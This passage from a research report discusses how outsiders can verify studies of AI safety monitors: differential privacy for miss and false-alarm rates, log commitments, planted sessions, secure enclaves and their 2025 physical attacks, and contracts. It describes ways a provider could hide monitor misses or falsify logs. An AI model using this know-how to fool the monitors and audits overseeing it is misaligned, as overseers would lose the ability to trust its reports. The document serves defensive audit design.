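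No law sets a value of epsilon below which data become anonymous, and none requires adding noise. A regulator would ask whether anyone could reasonably identify a person from the results, and epsilon is only part of the answer. The US standards institute NIST warns that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's official guidance on judging promises such as a software vendor's claim that nobody can be re-identified.

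An epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of data it protects and the period it covers. A list of real deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things* gives Apple's epsilon for learning new words from keyboards as 16 per user per day. Over 30 days, the formal total could reach 480, although Apple adds the noise on the device and so never receives the raw words. Urania's epsilon of 0.04 is 1/400 of Apple's daily figure, but it protects one conversation rather than a day of someone's activity.

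*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that delta, too, is often misinterpreted. It favours describing privacy through the error rates of an attacker's test, much like the last column of the first table above. In *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual pair of numbers gives an incomplete and potentially misleading picture. They recommend Gaussian differential privacy instead, which makes different systems easier to compare.

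A provider would have a good case under the EDPB's draft criteria if its whole study had a user-level epsilon of 1 or less. The results would contain no individual records to isolate or link and would support only weak conclusions about any one user. An epsilon of 17 would add little to that case, so the provider would have to rely on other evidence, such as large groups and a failed attempt to identify people.

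The report should state the unit, the period, the caps, delta and the total epsilon across all releases. It should also translate epsilon into an attacker's odds, since few officials will know what exp(ε) means.

### What survives the noise

| Measurement | Can a study publish it under differential privacy? |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Yes, with almost no loss of accuracy |
| Miss rate on known harms | Roughly; noise of 3 on nine misses among 52 harms gives 12% to 23% |
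| Miss rate on all harms | Yes, if reviewers have already found the misses and the study counts one or a few per user |
| Coverage | Yes for ordinary users, but a cap can hide a gap in a few large accounts |
| Variation | Yes for false alarms; for misses, in one table of separate groups and not every week |

Capping the number of exchanges counted per account can hide gaps in coverage, because a gap often affects a whole system rather than scattered users. If the 133 million exchanges that Anthropic's filters skipped had come through ten accounts, a cap of 10,000 per account would have reduced the reported count to 100,000. The coverage table should therefore list a provider's own testing and contractor accounts on a separate line, with no cap.

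## Checking that the traffic and the results are genuine

The rules that stop researchers from reading private traffic also stop them from noticing missing records. A researcher who gets a few totals, or a sample inside a locked facility, can't see that one product had no sessions in March, as someone with the company's full logs could. Output checking doesn't help, because the checkers look at what leaves the facility and don't learn whether the right records went in.

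A study can go wrong in at least five ways, listed here in the order they would arise. Any of them could result from fraud, but honest mistakes are probably more common.

1. The company samples the wrong products. Auto mode's miss rate ran from 53% to 93% across the kinds of work in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, so leaving out one kind can change the answer.
2. Somebody filters the logs first. An engineer might drop sessions that the safety team has set aside for investigation, which are the likeliest to contain harm. In the invented month, a filter that removed 85 of the 170 misses and nothing else would cut the miss rate from 17% to 9%.
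3. The company tests a newer monitor than the one its users had, or the same model with different instructions.
4. The company supplies the labels, so harms that its own staff overlooked count as harmless.
5. The company withholds results it dislikes. If the true miss rate is 17% and a company runs five tests on 52 harmful actions each, the best of the five will typically come out at about 11%.

### Half of Facebook's American users

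The dataset of shared web addresses that Facebook released under differential privacy left out US users with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half the total. This fault was unrelated to the noise added for privacy. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that academics had used the data for two years when Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, found the problem by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook published separately on its most popular posts. Facebook apologised, but some researchers said they had lost months of work.

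Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, repeated their analysis on the corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The omission had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests it was accidental. Two other methods in the original paper had also given 7%, which hinted at the error, but the three-point gap could have had other causes, such as differences between phone and desktop use.

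Giglietto's check worked because Facebook had published a second set of figures on the same activity. An AI company could allow similar checks by publishing simple totals, such as sessions per product per month. Its finance staff could prepare these totals, rather than the team that supplies data to the study.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

Around the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran experiments with outside academics. In one, some users had their feeds sorted by time from late September to late December, while a control group kept Facebook's usual algorithm. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the time-sorted one.

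During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to that feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Press reports and a congressional inquiry had described such changes, but the paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of the changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, using the web address dataset that had once lacked half the users. The share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. A considerable part of the 40.9% may have come from these temporary changes. The estimate is rough because the periods don't line up exactly and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

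González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, still reject the charge that the project's academics, themselves included, gave industry partners control over the coding of variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* points out that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Both may be right, since academics can control every step of an analysis while the company changes the system they are studying. A provider that knows researchers will sample May's traffic could likewise make its monitor stricter that month, and the study's results would be accurate for May but unrepresentative of how the monitor usually performs.

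The project's newest study, from July 2026, found that untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But Rizoiu, of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), notes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. The study therefore measured exposure only to sources that had already been detected. By one estimate, misleading COVID vaccine posts that nobody flagged had 46 times the impact of everything the fact-checkers caught. A miss rate based on a provider's own list of incidents would likewise leave out the incidents that nobody detected.

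### Fixing the logs before anyone draws a sample

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix the contents of its logs without showing them to anyone. The company publishes a short code computed from the data. Nobody can work back from the code to the data, and the company cannot later produce different data that match it. In a monitor study, this could work as follows:

1. After each action, the provider adds a random number to the record and computes a hash of the two together. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short record and testing the guess against its hash. The record includes the monitor's verdict and version.
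2. Every night, software hashes the day's hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains. An outside body dates and publishes this code with the number of records.
3. Only then do outsiders choose record numbers at random.
4. The provider delivers those records to the research environment, each with the few hashes needed to recompute the published code. If anyone has altered a record, the codes won't match.
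5. The researchers publish the number of records that the provider could not deliver.

Even if all 10 million actions in the invented month went into one code, each record would need only 24 extra hashes, which is less than a kilobyte.

The provider has to commit to its logs quickly, because if it waited a month, it could filter them first. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider runs the model it advertises, has the provider return a commitment with every answer. An agent provider could similarly give each user a receipt that lets them check later that the published code covers their session.

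Users have a right to delete their data, so some records may be gone before the sample is drawn. If 0.5% were gone, about 11,000 of 2.2 million sampled actions would be missing. The sample should contain only about 220 harmful actions, so a dishonest provider could hide them all among the deletions. Drawing the sample within a day or two of each commitment would keep the number of missing records small.

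#### Why outsiders should choose the records

A company that picks its own sample can deceive even a careful auditor. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a sample can look representative and pass a fairness test even when the full dataset fails it. The paper advises auditors to use larger samples and to keep the right to examine the full data or request more.

A company can manipulate an audit if it knows in advance what the auditor will check. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what they found, so the regulators' results looked clean.

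A provider that knew which 2.2 million actions were in the sample could lower the measured miss rate from 17% to 10% by changing the verdict on 15 of the 37 misses. Godinot and colleagues propose that the audited company answer a much larger set of cases and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset by a cryptographic method that hides from the company which cases were chosen. In their simulations, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat. But the chance remained very small on a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, and harmful agent actions are far rarer than that. Committing to the monitor's verdicts every night seems better, because the provider fixes them before anyone has searched the traffic for misses.

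### Planted records that must reappear

Outside researchers can also open ordinary accounts, run agents on invented projects and record each session. Once the provider has published its code, the researchers can ask for proof that the log includes those sessions. This doesn't risk anyone's privacy, because the sessions are their own.

Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of catching manipulation as 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*, and the same formula works for dropped records. Here *m*/*n* is the share of records the company drops or alters, *k* is the number of planted records, and *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a planted record. The table assumes *q* is 0.8.

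| Share of records dropped | 5 planted | 50 planted | 300 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 18% | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 33% | 91% |
| 0.0017% (the 170 misses) | Less than 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.4% |

The formula holds only if the planted records are as likely to disappear as any others. Five planted accounts could have exposed the omission of half of Facebook's US users, but only if at least one of the five lacked obvious political leanings, as the omitted users did. A monitor study should plant sessions in every product and on every type of account it covers.

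As the bottom row shows, ordinary planted sessions will not reveal a provider that removes only the monitor's misses, but planted sessions that the monitor misses might. If a provider deleted 70 of the 170 misses, ten planted misses would expose it about 98% of the time, with the same *q*. However, the provider would first have to find those misses, which is the hardest part of the study. Selective deletion is a more realistic worry for harms that the provider already knows about.

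### Actions that never reached the log

A commitment covers only what the provider recorded. In an invented example from Zhao (2026), *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that signing an agent's own log can never establish that the log is complete. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications. A tamper-evident log kept by the software running the agent exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

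Designers of logging systems know about this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at points that an agent cannot bypass, such as tool calls. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

Researchers without such recorders need a second record from a system that the monitoring team doesn't run. A deployer's mail gateway or code repository would be enough for the deployer's own agents. For a whole product, the provider's billing system may be the best source, at least where customers pay by use. If billing shows 10 million tool calls and the log has 9.8 million, someone has to explain the missing 200,000.

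### Secure hardware and attestation

Researchers also need to know which monitor judged the records. A provider can publish a commitment to the monitor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes such commitments as the standard way to prevent a company from switching models after an audit. The commitment should cover the monitor's instructions and thresholds as well as its weights.

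Secure hardware can then provide evidence that the committed monitor did the work. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for testing AI models:

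1. The auditor and the provider check the enclave's attestation. The auditor then uploads the test in encrypted form, and the provider uploads the model.
2. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the overall result, so neither side sees the other's material.
3. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A public log stores the statement.
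4. When someone later uses the model, an enclave can attest that the answer came from the model that took the test.

The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves, without graphics processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Running the model outside an enclave cost $2.61 on the same number of processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics processor multiplied it by about 22, making the prototype about 48 times as expensive as using a graphics processor without an enclave. At 1,000 tokens per action, checking 2.2 million actions would cost about $128,000 in the enclave and $2,600 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

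#### The 2025 attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. Keysight (2025) reports that two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, used devices costing $50 to $1,000 that connect to the server's memory. The attacks broke both the secrecy of the data and the attestation. They worked only on an older type of memory, but a third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the newer type. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, although the attacker must also control the operating system.

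Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its hardware. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against these attacks. His point matters more for a monitor study because the company under test may own the machines and run their operating systems, so an attestation from its own data centre is much weaker evidence than one from a data centre run by someone else.

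An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek (2025) proposes tying the attestation to hardware in a trusted data centre. If the study has to use the provider's computers, an outside inspector could seal the servers and check them afterwards.

Even an unbroken enclave proves only which program ran, not that the input was complete. If the provider leaves out the worst sessions, the enclave will still correctly attest to a result from an incomplete log. Researchers can partly fix this by having the attested program check each record against the published code and count the missing records. This ties the result to the committed log, but it can't detect sessions that never entered the log.

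### Contracts, registration and observers

Technical checks cannot make a company publish a bad result, so the academics on the 2020 election project settled their publication rights in advance. *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that they would publish whatever they found without interference. Meta could still refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, as the project's official observer explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. A monitor study should set a deadline for such objections, limit them to specific passages, and allow none to error rates.

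Researchers can also register the analysis before they see any data, listing every table they will publish so that readers would notice if one were missing. Registration also addresses cheating that inspection alone misses. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) explains that a company can try many models and disclose only the most flattering one, and that retraining that model from the same code and data would not reveal the others. Combining code and data audits with a registered plan can confirm that the model came from the search the company declared.

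The Facebook feed experiment was registered in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its feed. A provider should therefore file a dated notice of every change to its monitor during the sampling period, including temporary ones.

Meta paid for the 2020 project, but the academics took no money from the company. This protected their independence, but many universities cannot themselves pay for the research assistants such a project needs. An outside funder could cover those costs. In a monitor study, it should first fund the people who label the actions, since their judgements determine the miss rate.

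The project also had a rapporteur, an independent observer who documents how a study was run. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison watched 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics never held the raw data, but they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

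Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer information. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said some network data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the papers with the smallest expected effects first, though these were also the easiest to analyse.

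The papers left out the emergency feed changes even though Wagner was present. A rapporteur for a monitor study should therefore have the right to question the engineers who change the monitor, as well as the researchers.

Penalties for false data are the least developed of these checks. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models that give officials incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. A voluntary university study involves no such request, so the fine would not apply, but the study's contract could require a named executive to certify that the logs are complete and make the company pay for a repeat study if they prove incomplete.

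### Which checks to put first

The right priority depends on the measurement, and so does the price to the company.

| Measurement | Most important checks | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Nightly commitments, random selection by outsiders | Some engineering; the hashes for 10 million actions take up about 320 megabytes |
| Miss rate on known harms | A commitment to the incident list before testing, an attested monitor version | Revealing how many incidents it knows about; extra computing |
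| Miss rate on all harms | Outside labelling, planted harmful actions | Letting outsiders read sessions, and about a year of skilled work if the company pays for it |
| Coverage | A second record that the monitoring team doesn't control, planted sessions in every product | Reconciling two systems and revealing traffic volumes |
| Variation | A complete product list, dated notices of monitor changes, a registered set of comparisons | Less freedom to change the monitor quietly or choose which comparisons to publish |

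A company that isn't ready for an outside study could start making nightly commitments to its logs now. The commitments reveal no transcripts, and without them, researchers who later study this period could not tell whether anyone had edited the logs in the meantime.
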